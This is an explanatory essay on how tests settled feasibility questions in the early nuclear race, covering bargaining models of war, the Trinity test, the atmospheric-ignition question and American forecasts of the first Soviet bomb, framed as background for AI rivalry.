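# Feasibility questions settled by tests in the nuclear and missile races, and what they imply for rivalry over AI

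## Background: what a test can settle between rivals

Between 1945 and 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union each built three new kinds of weapon: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile. Before each one existed, well-informed people disagreed about whether it would work at all. Whether anyone can make a device or system work is a feasibility question, as distinct from questions about how many exist or who has them. The dispute usually ended with a demonstration, a full trial of the actual device whose success shows that it works.

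The two governments also faced questions that testing their own weapons could not answer. In the late 1950s, American officials argued over how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had deployed. Somebody in Moscow knew the number, but nobody in Washington did, and firing an American missile would not have revealed it. Satellite photographs eventually settled the argument. A fact like this, which one side knows and the other does not, is called private information. Shared uncertainty is ignorance of a fact that no side knows. Companies and governments that compete over artificial intelligence now argue about both, which is why the older record is of interest to them.

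### The weapons in brief

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium can split it, releasing energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which grows only if enough material is close enough together. A gun-type bomb meets this condition by firing one piece of uranium into another, and an implosion bomb meets it by squeezing a plutonium core with explosives.

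In fusion, light nuclei (usually heavy forms of hydrogen) join and release energy, but only at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear bomb, or "the Super" in early documents, uses a fission bomb to reach those temperatures and gets much of its yield from fusion. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, measured in tons, kilotons or megatons of TNT.

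A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc, like a thrown stone. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, carries a warhead between continents this way, and the warhead must survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere at several kilometres a second.

### Four unknowns

"We don't know about their weapon" can mean at least four things, and different people hold the answer in each case.

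A feasibility question can be about a fact of nature, such as whether the heat of a fission bomb will set off fusion in a given arrangement of fuel. The answer is the same for every country, and nobody knows it until someone tries. In 1950, even the best American spy in Moscow could not have learned the answer, because the Soviets did not have it either.

A test can also settle whether a particular country is able to build a device. Physics may permit a device that the country lacks the metal, the engineers or the money to make. The builder knows more about this than any outsider does, yet may stay unsure until the device works. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) present a mathematical model of two states racing for a new weapon. In one case, neither state knows its own research capability, or even whether its resources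 contribute to progress at all. They regard this case as a lower bound on knowledge, since real states usually have some idea of how to build what they are pursuing.

A rival's progress is harder to judge. Its scientists know what they have done so far but not when they will finish, and outsiders know even less. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state working on a nuclear weapon while another monitors it imperfectly. Chance governs both when the programme advances and when the other state finds out.

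The last unknown is the size of a rival's stockpile. Someone in the rival's government has the number on record, but the government will not disclose it, or would not be believed if it did.

One test can answer more of these questions for one audience than for another. The American test of July 1945 showed every country that learned of it that atomic bombs were physically possible. The Americans already knew this when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so they learned from that test how far the Soviet programme had come. Neither test showed how many bombs the other side would have a year later.

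### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

Rivals' beliefs about weapons matter because they shape the terms each would accept in a settlement. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why rivals fail to settle. It starts from the puzzle of why they fight at all when war is costly. For any outcome a war might produce, both sides would do better to agree on that outcome beforehand and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

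Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two parties dividing $100. Either can choose to fight for the whole sum, in which case each has an even chance of winning and pays $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than war. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of the prize, A will accept any share above *p* − *c*A and B will concede any share up to *p* + *c*B. Fearon calls the space between these limits the bargaining range. It always exists if the prize is divisible, neither side likes gambling, and both agree on *p*.

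Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still miss a bargain. He doubts that a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, explains much, since states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain. The first convincing reason is private information combined with a motive to misstate it. If both parties in the $100 example feel certain of winning, each values war at $80 and no split satisfies both. They could share what they know, but a state that wants better terms has reason to exaggerate its strength, and a state planning a surprise has reason to hide it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew the strength of its own reformed army. It could not use this knowledge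 to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

The other reason is that a side may be unable to bind itself to a promise, which Fearon calls a commitment problem. Suppose both sides know that A will be stronger next year. A would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, but no court will enforce the promise. The most A can do today is hand over the entire prize for one period, and this may not make up for everything B expects to lose later. In Fearon's model, B attacks when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ exceeds *c*B(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. War can therefore occur even when both sides fully agree about who is stronger.

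### What shared uncertainty adds

A new weapon makes *p* depend on something nobody yet knows. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10. A has a weapon that might not work. If it fails, A wins a war 50% of the time, and if it works, 80%.

Each side starts with a prior, the probability it gives a claim before seeing new evidence. If both give success a probability of 0.5, both estimate A's chance of winning at 65%. War is then worth 55 to A and 25 to B, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 55 and 75 to fighting. Their uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal here, because they have the same prior.

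If A now puts the odds at 0.9 and B puts them at 0.1, A estimates its chance of winning at 77% and demands at least 67. B estimates A's chance at 53% and offers at most 63. There is no longer a settlement both would accept, even though neither side is hiding anything.

| Situation | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Both put the odds of success at 0.5 | 55 | 75 |
| A puts them at 0.9, B at 0.1 | 67 | 63 |
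| After a successful test | 70 | 90 |
| After a failed test | 40 | 60 |

Only a large disagreement closes the range. The weapon is worth 30 points and the two sides would lose 20 between them in a war, so their estimates of the chance that it works must differ by more than two thirds. A smaller disagreement is enough if the weapon is more powerful. If success raised A's chance of victory from 50% to 100%, the estimates would need to differ by more than two fifths.

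The last two rows of the table show that a test can make a deal possible or break an existing one. Rivals who disagreed before the test share an estimate after it, whatever the result, which gives them 20 points of room for a deal. Rivals who already shared an estimate may lose the deal they had. Suppose they settled at 65. A success raises A's minimum to 70, so A wants to reopen the terms. A failure lowers B's maximum to 60, so B wants to reopen them. Either way, the deal breaks unless something binds them to it. No other fixed split would do better, because none is both above 70 and below 60.

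They could instead agree in advance that A gets 80 if the weapon works and 50 if it does not. Each figure is within the range that would hold after that result, so neither side would later want to fight over it. Even if A put the chance of success at 0.9 and B put it at 0.1, both could sign, because A would expect to receive 77 and B would expect to give up 53. But such a bargain requires a test that both sides can see and a result that both interpret the same way, and a secret test provides neither. The example also assumes that a single success immediately changes the odds in a war, but a country that has tested one device may not have a second to use.

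### Can optimism on both sides cause war?

Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational people with the same information should reach the same probability. On this view, rational leaders could arrive at 0.9 and 0.1 only if they had private information. Fearon also mentions that analysts in different countries may judge the effect of a new technology differently because the world is complicated, but he counts this as a limit on rationality. Disagreement over whether an untried weapon is feasible looks very much like this second case.

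Political scientists have argued over whether such disagreement, which they call mutual optimism, can cause a war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had called it the usual cause of wars. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational states would reason their way out of it, and they illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. Alice rolls a 4 and thinks her chances are good until she realizes that Bob would agree only with a 4 or better, so she can at best tie. She therefore declines with a 4, and so does Bob. The same reasoning then rules out playing with a 5. Two players who would agree only with a 6 are sure to tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that optimism alone cannot cause a war if war needs the consent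 of both sides, both know it is about to start, and they share a prior. With a "hot line" between the capitals, at least one side would always call and settle.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that Fey and Ramsay's proof depends on letting one side impose a settlement on an opponent who would rather fight. Slantchev and Tarar give an example in which war is worth a quarter of the prize to one state, but it must accept a settlement worth a fifth because the other state has chosen to negotiate. In the usual model of a crisis, by contrast, one state makes an offer and the other may refuse and fight. The paper shows that war happens in this model exactly when both states are optimistic.

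Slantchev and Tarar's model fits the weapon example closely. Suppose A has less than 40 now and has secretly tested its weapon, so it knows whether the weapon works, while B still thinks the chances are even. B can offer 70, which A will accept whatever the result, leaving B with 30. Or B can offer 40. If the weapon failed, A accepts and B keeps 60; if it works, A fights and B ends with 10 on average. Offering 40 is therefore worth 35 to B on average, so B takes the gamble, and war follows half the time. By Slantchev and Tarar's formula, B will gamble unless it puts the probability of a working weapon above 0.6. If A were as ignorant as B, B would offer 55 and A would accept. The weapon and B's beliefs are the same in both versions, so the danger comes entirely from A knowing something that B does not.

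In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) drop the assumption that war needs both sides' consent and let either side start one. One of their examples concerns an unproven technology, such as poison gas in the First World War. A country may be able to attack with the technology, only defend against it, or do neither, and only that country knows which. When two countries that can only defend face each other, both expect to do well in a war (each puts its chance of winning at 17 in 30), but neither attacks. When a country that can attack faces one that can do neither, war follows even though one of them is pessimistic. So in this setting, mutual optimism is neither necessary for war nor always sufficient.

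Fey and Ramsay's 2007 argument works because Bob's willingness to play reveals something about Bob's die. If A and B have read the same physics but started from different priors, A learns nothing new from B's willingness to fight, and the chain of second thoughts never begins. Fey and Ramsay concede that war may then be possible, and this concession is the most useful part of the dispute for feasibility questions. They also show that, in their mathematics, a difference in priors amounts to an error in handling information. Whether to call such leaders irrational is partly a matter of taste. Physicists with access to the same calculations did disagree about new weapons, and when the evidence is thin it is hard to say which of them was making the error.

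### Arming that a rival cannot see clearly

All of this assumes that A has a weapon programme, but A chooses whether to have one, and B may not be able to tell whether it does. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that peace holds if B can see A start to arm, because A knows that B would attack before the weapon was ready and so does not start. If A can arm unseen, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before B finds out. B knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes when A was not arming at all. The more effective preventive war is, the more likely B is to make that mistake. Their historical case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

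The 2016 model by Bas and Coe, which follows the rivalry over time, gives a similar result. The watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent, and it can be surprised or strike in error. In later work, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a programme tend to come when it is rudimentary or seems close to success, and seldom in between. A state that expects generous terms near the end has reason to refuse modest ones at the start. According to *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2011), war before either side has the weapon is more likely when one side has the better chance of getting it, and when both fear that its arrival would bring war anyway.

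Learning more about a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the racing model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state trades speed against safety, and an accident by the winner harms both. States sacrifice less safety for speed when they learn they are far apart, and more when they learn they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory.

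Doubt about feasibility also changes the case for preventive war. Suppose B in the example can either fight now, at even odds, or wait, after which the two sides will divide the prize according to their chances of winning. Fighting gives B 40 on average, while waiting gives it 50 if A's weapon fails and 20 if it works. B should therefore wait if it thinks the weapon has a one in ten chance of working, and fight if it puts the chance above one in three. News that a third country had made the same device work could raise B's estimate above that threshold, even if A's own laboratories had done nothing new.

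## 1939–1945: why one atomic bomb was tested and the other was not

Chemists in Germany reported evidence in January 1939 that the uranium nucleus can split. By 1943 the United States had set up a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to turn this discovery into a bomb. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory, which was part of the Manhattan Project, a much larger programme that General Leslie Groves ran for the Army.

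The laboratory built two kinds of bomb. It did not fully test the gun-type bomb before its use in war, and the first one ever fired destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Its scientists would not take that risk with the implosion bomb, so they fired one on a steel tower in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in the Trinity test. The same people built both bombs under the same time pressure, so the contrast is good evidence of which feasibility questions they thought they could answer by calculation.

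### A gun that engineers understood

According to the Army's official history, *Manhattan*, some of the Los Alamos staff thought a gun-type bomb was almost certain to work if properly designed, because engineers already knew a lot about guns. Only the uranium was new, and physicists could learn most of what they needed to know about it without detonating any.

Bishop and Spivey (2021) report in *Trinity revisited* that the laboratory took apart four university accelerators, rebuilt them at Los Alamos and used them on extremely small samples to measure how readily neutrons split uranium and plutonium nuclei. Within two years its figures were surprisingly close to today's. The staff also needed to know the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. They had too little time and material to measure it directly for bare metal, so they inferred it from smaller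 amounts and from assemblies that reflected neutrons back inward. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, a history from the laboratory, reports that the staff rigorously tested every component of the gun-type bomb and that these tests left only a very small chance of a malfunction.

The scarcity of enriched uranium was another reason not to test the gun-type bomb. By Carr's account, the uranium arrived so slowly that a second bomb would not have been ready until later in the autumn, so a test in July would have used up the only one. The lack of a test is therefore only partly evidence of confidence in the design, although Groves did consider a test unnecessary, as he wrote in his April 1945 *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*.

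Laboratory measurement could also rule a design out before anyone built it. Los Alamos had planned a plutonium gun as well, but in the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found that plutonium from a reactor contained more of the isotope plutonium-240 than the earlier samples from a cyclotron (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, *Manhattan District History*, 1961). The nuclei of this isotope split on their own and release neutrons. In a gun, those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would go off with only a small part of its intended force.

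The discovery left implosion as the only way to use plutonium in a bomb, and the United States had already spent a billion dollars on plutonium. Hawkins and his co-authors, writing just after the war, called implosion "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one".

### What the parts could not show about implosion

An implosion bomb has to squeeze its core evenly from every side, and nobody had made explosives do this before. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around the problem in August 1944. Over the next months his staff ran hundreds of experiments on the explosive charges and calculated the motion of the metal on punched-card machines, and they grew more confident as they worked. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, describes the bomb effort as moving from doubtful to probable between July 1944 and April 1945.

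Probable success was still not enough to justify skipping a test, for reasons the laboratory had written down before the crisis over the plutonium gun. The *Memorandum On Test Of Implosion Gadget* (1944), dated 16 February, argues for a full trial because no laboratory could reproduce the temperature of the reaction or the pressure inside the device. Physicists had only imperfect knowledge of how nuclei behave at that temperature. They also expected to know the pressure poorly, and it might differ from one firing to the next.

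The uranium in the gun-type bomb would also become far hotter than anything in a laboratory. But those conditions would arise only after the chain reaction was well under way, so not understanding them cast more doubt on how strong the explosion would be than on whether it would happen. In an implosion bomb, the explosives had to create unfamiliar pressures before the chain reaction began. If they did this badly, there might be little or no nuclear explosion.

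It was also difficult to get everything right at once. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed the test, wrote of the "enormous step" from experiments and theory to a practical device. *The Trinity test* (Grant, 2020) quotes a 1965 interview in which Oppenheimer recalled that it had been very reasonable, on the day, to think that one of the many things they needed was not in order. If a device depends on fifty separate things and each is 99% certain to go right, the chance that all fifty do is only about 60%. Testing each part can improve those odds, but it cannot reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

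### Paying for a test

A test would consume plutonium that could otherwise go into a weapon, and in early 1944 there was barely enough for essential experiments. Seyl (2025), in *Engineering against the clock*, explains that Groves tentatively agreed to one anyway because if an atomic bomb was going to fail, it had to fail in secret. Bainbridge pointed out that a dud over enemy territory would lose the advantage of surprise and might give the enemy a large amount of recoverable plutonium.

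Groves required that the scientists be able to recover the plutonium if the device failed to produce a nuclear explosion. They considered firing it inside a tank of water, or over a huge heap of sand that they could sift afterwards. They settled on Jumbo, a steel vessel 25 feet long that weighed 214 tons and cost $12 million. It had to withstand the conventional explosives if the nuclear reaction never started. Oppenheimer warned Groves in March 1944 that the vessel would almost certainly shatter if the reaction did start. According to *The Plans*, a chapter of a Los Alamos history, almost no steelmaker in the country believed he could make such a vessel, and the laboratory did not place the order until August.

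By the time Jumbo reached New Mexico in the spring of 1945, Oppenheimer had told his staff to plan without it. The steel vessel was worth using only if the bomb was likely to fail and plutonium was scarce. The scientists had since become more confident in the bomb and had more plutonium, and exploding the bomb inside the vessel would have spoiled nearly every measurement they wanted. Workers hoisted the unused vessel onto a separate tower 800 yards from the bomb.

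A failed test would still have delayed the program. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, told Bishop and Spivey that the laboratory would have needed time to find the cause, and would then have had to change the design and run a second test to confirm that the change worked. The second test would have used material that went into the wartime bombs.

The date of the test had to do with bargaining, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, in Germany, to discuss post-war Europe and the war with Japan. Groves wanted Truman to know before the talks whether the United States had a working bomb. When a thunderstorm arrived on the night of the test, Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the firing by an hour and a half, to 5:30 in the morning, but would not put it off to another day.

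### The last forecasts

On 14 July, two days before Trinity, the physicist Edward Creutz fired a full-size copy of the device without any plutonium in it. This was the closest the laboratory could come to a full trial without using up its plutonium. The first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak to set off a full nuclear explosion. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, rechecked the data in the hours that followed and concluded that the force would be adequate. He was right, but the episode shows a weakness of partial trials. The instruments recorded signals from which someone had to calculate whether the bomb would work, and the first calculation was wrong.

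At a meeting shortly before the test, Bethe went through everything the laboratory knew and did not know about the bomb, and the physicist Frederick Reines came away dejected. "It seemed as though we didn't know anything," Reines recalled in *Countdown*, another chapter of the same Los Alamos history. Bethe later listed the doubts: whether they had done everything right, whether even the principle was right, and whether they had overlooked a slip in some minor point.

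The scientists also ran a betting pool on the yield. Their guesses appear here beside the laboratory's own forecast and the later measurements.

| Forecast or measurement | Tons of TNT |
|---|---|
| Norman Ramsey, physicist (reputedly) | 0 |
| Oppenheimer (reputedly) | 200 |
| George Kistiakowsky, head of the explosives division | about 1,000 |
| Laboratory's most probable figure, 10 July | 4,000 |
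| Isidor Rabi, physicist and consultant | 18,000 |
| Edward Teller, physicist | 45,000 |
| Official yield | 21,000 |
| Los Alamos reassessment, 2021 | 24,800 |

Teller's guess was 225 times Oppenheimer's, though both had access to the same calculations, which suggests that the calculations did little to constrain them. But the guesses were not all careful estimates. Rabi chose 18,000, the winning number, only because others had already taken all the low numbers when he arrived. The official forecast was not part of a game, but it was also too low. In April, Groves had given the Secretary of War a range of 4,000 to 6,000 tons, and the actual yield was several times higher.

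Kistiakowsky made a separate bet with Oppenheimer. In Carr's account, he staked a month's salary against ten dollars that the implosion charge would work, to calm Oppenheimer after the Creutz trial. In an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, Kistiakowsky put his stake at six or seven hundred dollars. Accepting those odds made sense only if he was at least 98% sure of winning or mainly wanted to reassure Oppenheimer.

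He was far less sure of the yield. He said he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of it, and so guessed low. According to the same programme, the physicists trusted their yield figures but doubted his explosives. Only firing the whole bomb could show whether the two groups' parts worked together.

The Trinity test settled the main question immediately. About forty seconds after the flash, as the shock wave passed, Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper and used the distance they moved to estimate the yield at 10,000 tons of TNT. *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) concludes that this estimate was a lower bound and was enough to declare the test a success.

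The strength of the explosion has taken much longer to establish. The first chemical analysis of the debris gave about 18,000 tons, with an uncertainty of about 20%. The official figure later rose to 21,000. In *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) examined thirteen samples of trinitite, the green glass that the fireball made from desert sand. The radioactive fragments that chemists counted in 1945 have since decayed into stable atoms that remain in the glass, and modern instruments can detect the tiny excess. The team estimated 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

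Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, obtained only 9,100 tons, give or take 4,500, from four samples they had bought. This result challenges higher estimates less than it appears to, because they attribute it to the plutonium core alone and their method assumes that caesium and plutonium settled into the glass in equal proportions. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the result too low.

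### A question that nobody could test

One fear about the bomb, by contrast, could not be safely settled by a test, because nobody would survive a bad result. In 1942 Teller had suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make light nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere burned.

Bethe, and later the physicist Emil Konopinski, worked through the problem on paper. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it radiates it away, so they compared the two rates. The reaction most likely to cause trouble was between two nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how readily these fuse, so they used the highest rate that theory allowed. They also assumed a temperature more than a hundred times that of a fission bomb. Even then, Hawkins and colleagues record, the reaction fell short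 of sustaining itself by a factor of 60.

Without knowing the true reaction rate, the physicists could still show that the air would not burn. They could replace every doubtful number with the most dangerous value possible and check that the reaction still failed to spread. This method could not show that an implosion bomb would work. Using the worst plausible value for every doubtful quantity would have led its designers to predict a dud, which is roughly what some of them bet on.

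Some doubt remained, though it had little to do with the arithmetic. In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report. According to the excerpt in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they found that a chain reaction was unlikely to start at any temperature, because the losses always outweighed the gains. But the historian Alex Wellerstein points out on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that they ended the report by allowing for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Wellerstein is not certain that physicists used exactly this reasoning before Trinity, but he expects it was similar.

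Segrè had felt the same unease at the time. Colleagues assured him that they had checked, but as a physicist he knew that even careful calculations can miss something nobody has imagined. The flash at Trinity lasted longer than James Conant, a senior government science adviser, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Popular accounts often give the risk as three in a million. The number comes from a later interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton recalled that he would have stopped the test if the risk had been higher than that, and that calculation put it slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. That scepticism seems right, because the physicists had compared energy gains with energy losses, and that comparison doesn't give the probability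 that they had missed a mechanism.

Bethe was more confident than his colleagues. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) told the public that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins". He estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, whereas the centres of ordinary stars are at about twenty million. The elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, and if they reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. Bethe treated this comparison with stars only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was partly theoretical. He insisted on a fresh calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb.

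According to Wellerstein, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, settled the question in 1979 by showing that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of twenty million megatons.

### What the test settled

Trinity removed the doubt about implosion at once. Groves reported to Stimson, in a memorandum titled *The Test*, that it had succeeded "beyond the most optimistic expectations". Forecasts of the weapon's power rose within days. A planning paper of 24 July 1945, now in the National Security Archive, puts the effect of each implosion bomb at 15,000 tons of TNT, about three times what Groves had expected in April. Another, the *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, rates a forthcoming uranium model at about two-thirds of "the test type",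 so planners were already comparing other bombs with the Trinity device.

But the test had been a single shot from a fixed tower. The Americans still had to show that an implosion bomb would work when dropped from an aircraft, and they did so over Nagasaki on 9 August. One success also gave little evidence of how often such bombs would fail, which mattered if pressures varied from one firing to the next, a concern raised in the 1944 memorandum.

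The desert test could not show what a bomb would do to a city. The staff measured the blast carefully, partly to choose the best height for an explosion, but the number of deaths depended on where people were. By Carr's figures, the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15,000 tons and had killed 64,500 people by mid-November. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful, at 21,000 tons, but had killed fewer people, nearly 40,000, because it exploded over a factory at the edge of town.

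A secret test also could not affect what Japan's leaders believed. The Allies threatened "prompt and utter destruction" in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan fought on. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the Soviet Union and everyone else that atomic bombs work, but the Japanese government still had to guess how many more the Americans had. That was private information, and the Americans had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Three Los Alamos physicists tried to overcome this problem by writing to Ryokichi Sagane, a Japanese colleague they had known at Berkeley. They told him as fellow scientists that the United States had fired three bombs in three weeks and that many more would follow. An aircraft dropped the letter during the Nagasaki raid. Japanese soldiers found it immediately, but Sagane did not receive it until October.

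Japan announced its surrender on 14 August, and the emperor's address referred to "a new and most cruel bomb". The Soviet Union had declared war on Japan six days earlier, and Japan was already under blockade after years of defeats. Carr considers the atomic bombs a key element in the decision, but expects people to debate for generations how much each cause contributed.

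## 1945–1949: the Soviet bomb and how the United States learned of it

After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Some scientists thought this was the only important secret the United States had ever held. In "Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy", a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared research to codebreaking. Knowing that a message means something helps a codebreaker most, because opponents sometimes mix in meaningless strings of characters. Likewise, Wiener argued, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it. The United States might have kept secret that a bomb was possible. Once it had revealed this, Wiener thought, capable scientists anywhere would need only a few years to develop one.

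Thorfin Hogness, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, wrote in the University of Chicago Magazine that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki "the great secret was out". Some of his colleagues denied that there had ever been one. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, the scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that Soviet physicists were just as able to discover how nuclei behave. In Wellerstein's account, they held that scientists in any country could discover the relevant facts of nature if they had the proper resources. The historian of science Steven Shapin likewise writes that other countries could make a bomb only if they knew what the Americans knew and spent what the Americans had spent.

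### What Hiroshima changed in Moscow

Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, on a modest scale, when the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. A 1994 report by the Federation of American Scientists quotes Stalin's order to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, to provide atomic weapons "in the shortest possible time", on the grounds that the balance of power had been destroyed. The bombing had shown Stalin both that the weapon worked and that a rival had it, and it is unclear from the order which mattered more to him.

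Doubt about feasibility helped keep wartime Germany's atomic programme small. The same report cites the writer Thomas Powers, who holds that German scientists convinced officials that the job was too big, slow and uncertain of success. Historians dispute whether the scientists believed this or were deliberately stalling. Nobody could have made that case to Stalin in the autumn of 1945. Soviet agents had been reporting on the American project for years, but the destruction of Hiroshima was much harder to doubt than spies' reports, which could be mistaken or planted.

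But Wiener's "fifty per cent" does not fit well with how long each country took. The Americans took about three years to get from the founding of the Manhattan Project in 1942 to the Trinity test, without knowing that a bomb would work. The Soviet Union took four years even though it knew. Britain also knew, and had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but did not test a bomb until October 1952. The comparison is rough, because both countries were recovering from the war and Britain had less money to spend. Still, it suggests that Wiener's figure applied to the physics, while most of the labour of making a bomb was in mines, reactors and chemical plants.

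### Publications, spies and low-grade ore

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described the methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium but left out implosion. Soviet readers could learn from it which of several very expensive processes had worked. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, lists information made public after the war among the Soviet advantages that American analysts overlooked, but does not estimate how much time this information saved.

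Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the implosion bomb, which Smyth had left out. He did it from conviction; his courier offered him $1,500 and reported that he "turned it down cold". The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that Fuchs and other spies together saved the Soviet Union about two years. William Burr (2009), of the National Security Archive, puts the time saved at a year or two, following the historian David Holloway.

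The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Pyotr Kapitsa, the country's most distinguished physicist, seems to have complained to Stalin about slavishly following Western ideas, and he left the project. But copying saved design work, and it meant that the Soviet scientists knew this particular design had worked, as well as that a bomb was possible. Trinity had in effect tested their design for them. They still did not know whether Soviet factories could reproduce it. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, after the explosion Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the programme, telephoned an observer who had also attended American tests in 1946 and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?"

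The Soviet Union also needed uranium, which neither spies nor published reports could supply. The United States controlled almost all the known high-grade ore, which Steury defines as ore containing at least 50% uranium. The Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1% or 2%. The Americans and British bought up foreign uranium supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the plutonium for the first Soviet test came from a reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. That reactor needed uranium to make plutonium.

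This complicates the estimates of time saved. When two jobs run side by side, the slower one sets the finishing date. Suppose producing the plutonium takes four years, and designing the bomb takes three years without spies and one year with them. The spies then save two years of design work, but the bomb is finished no sooner. Espionage could have brought the test forward by a year or two only if it also shortened the industrial work, perhaps by steering engineers away from processes that had failed in America, or if the design would otherwise have taken longer than the plutonium. The estimates are judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and the separate savings from knowing a bomb was feasible, from publications and from spies should not be added together, because they did not necessarily shorten the same work.

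### Forecasting a date

The open question in Washington was when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York recalls that most American atomic scientists expected it to take four or five years from the end of the war. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after Trinity. Other forecasts were less accurate. In the table below, the forecasts of Groves, Oppenheimer and Naval Intelligence come from *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, and those of the CIA and its predecessor come from Steury and Burr.

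| When | Who | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Most American atomic scientists | 1949 or 1950 |
| October 1946 | CIA's predecessor | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| April 1947 | Groves and Oppenheimer | About 1957 |
| April 1947 | Naval Intelligence | 1952 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | CIA | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
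| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same |
| **29 August 1949** | | **Actual test** |
| 20 September 1949 | CIA | Most probably mid-1953 |

Steury observes that the CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate as it studied the question longer. The last forecast in the table came out three weeks after the explosion, when other parts of the government were already sure it had happened. Burr attributes this to the analysts who wrote the estimates, who had become so absorbed in Soviet intentions that they had little contact with scientific intelligence.

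Scientists were not always better judges of how soon the Soviets would have a bomb. Oppenheimer knew as much as anyone about building one, but by 1947 he expected the Soviets to need another decade.

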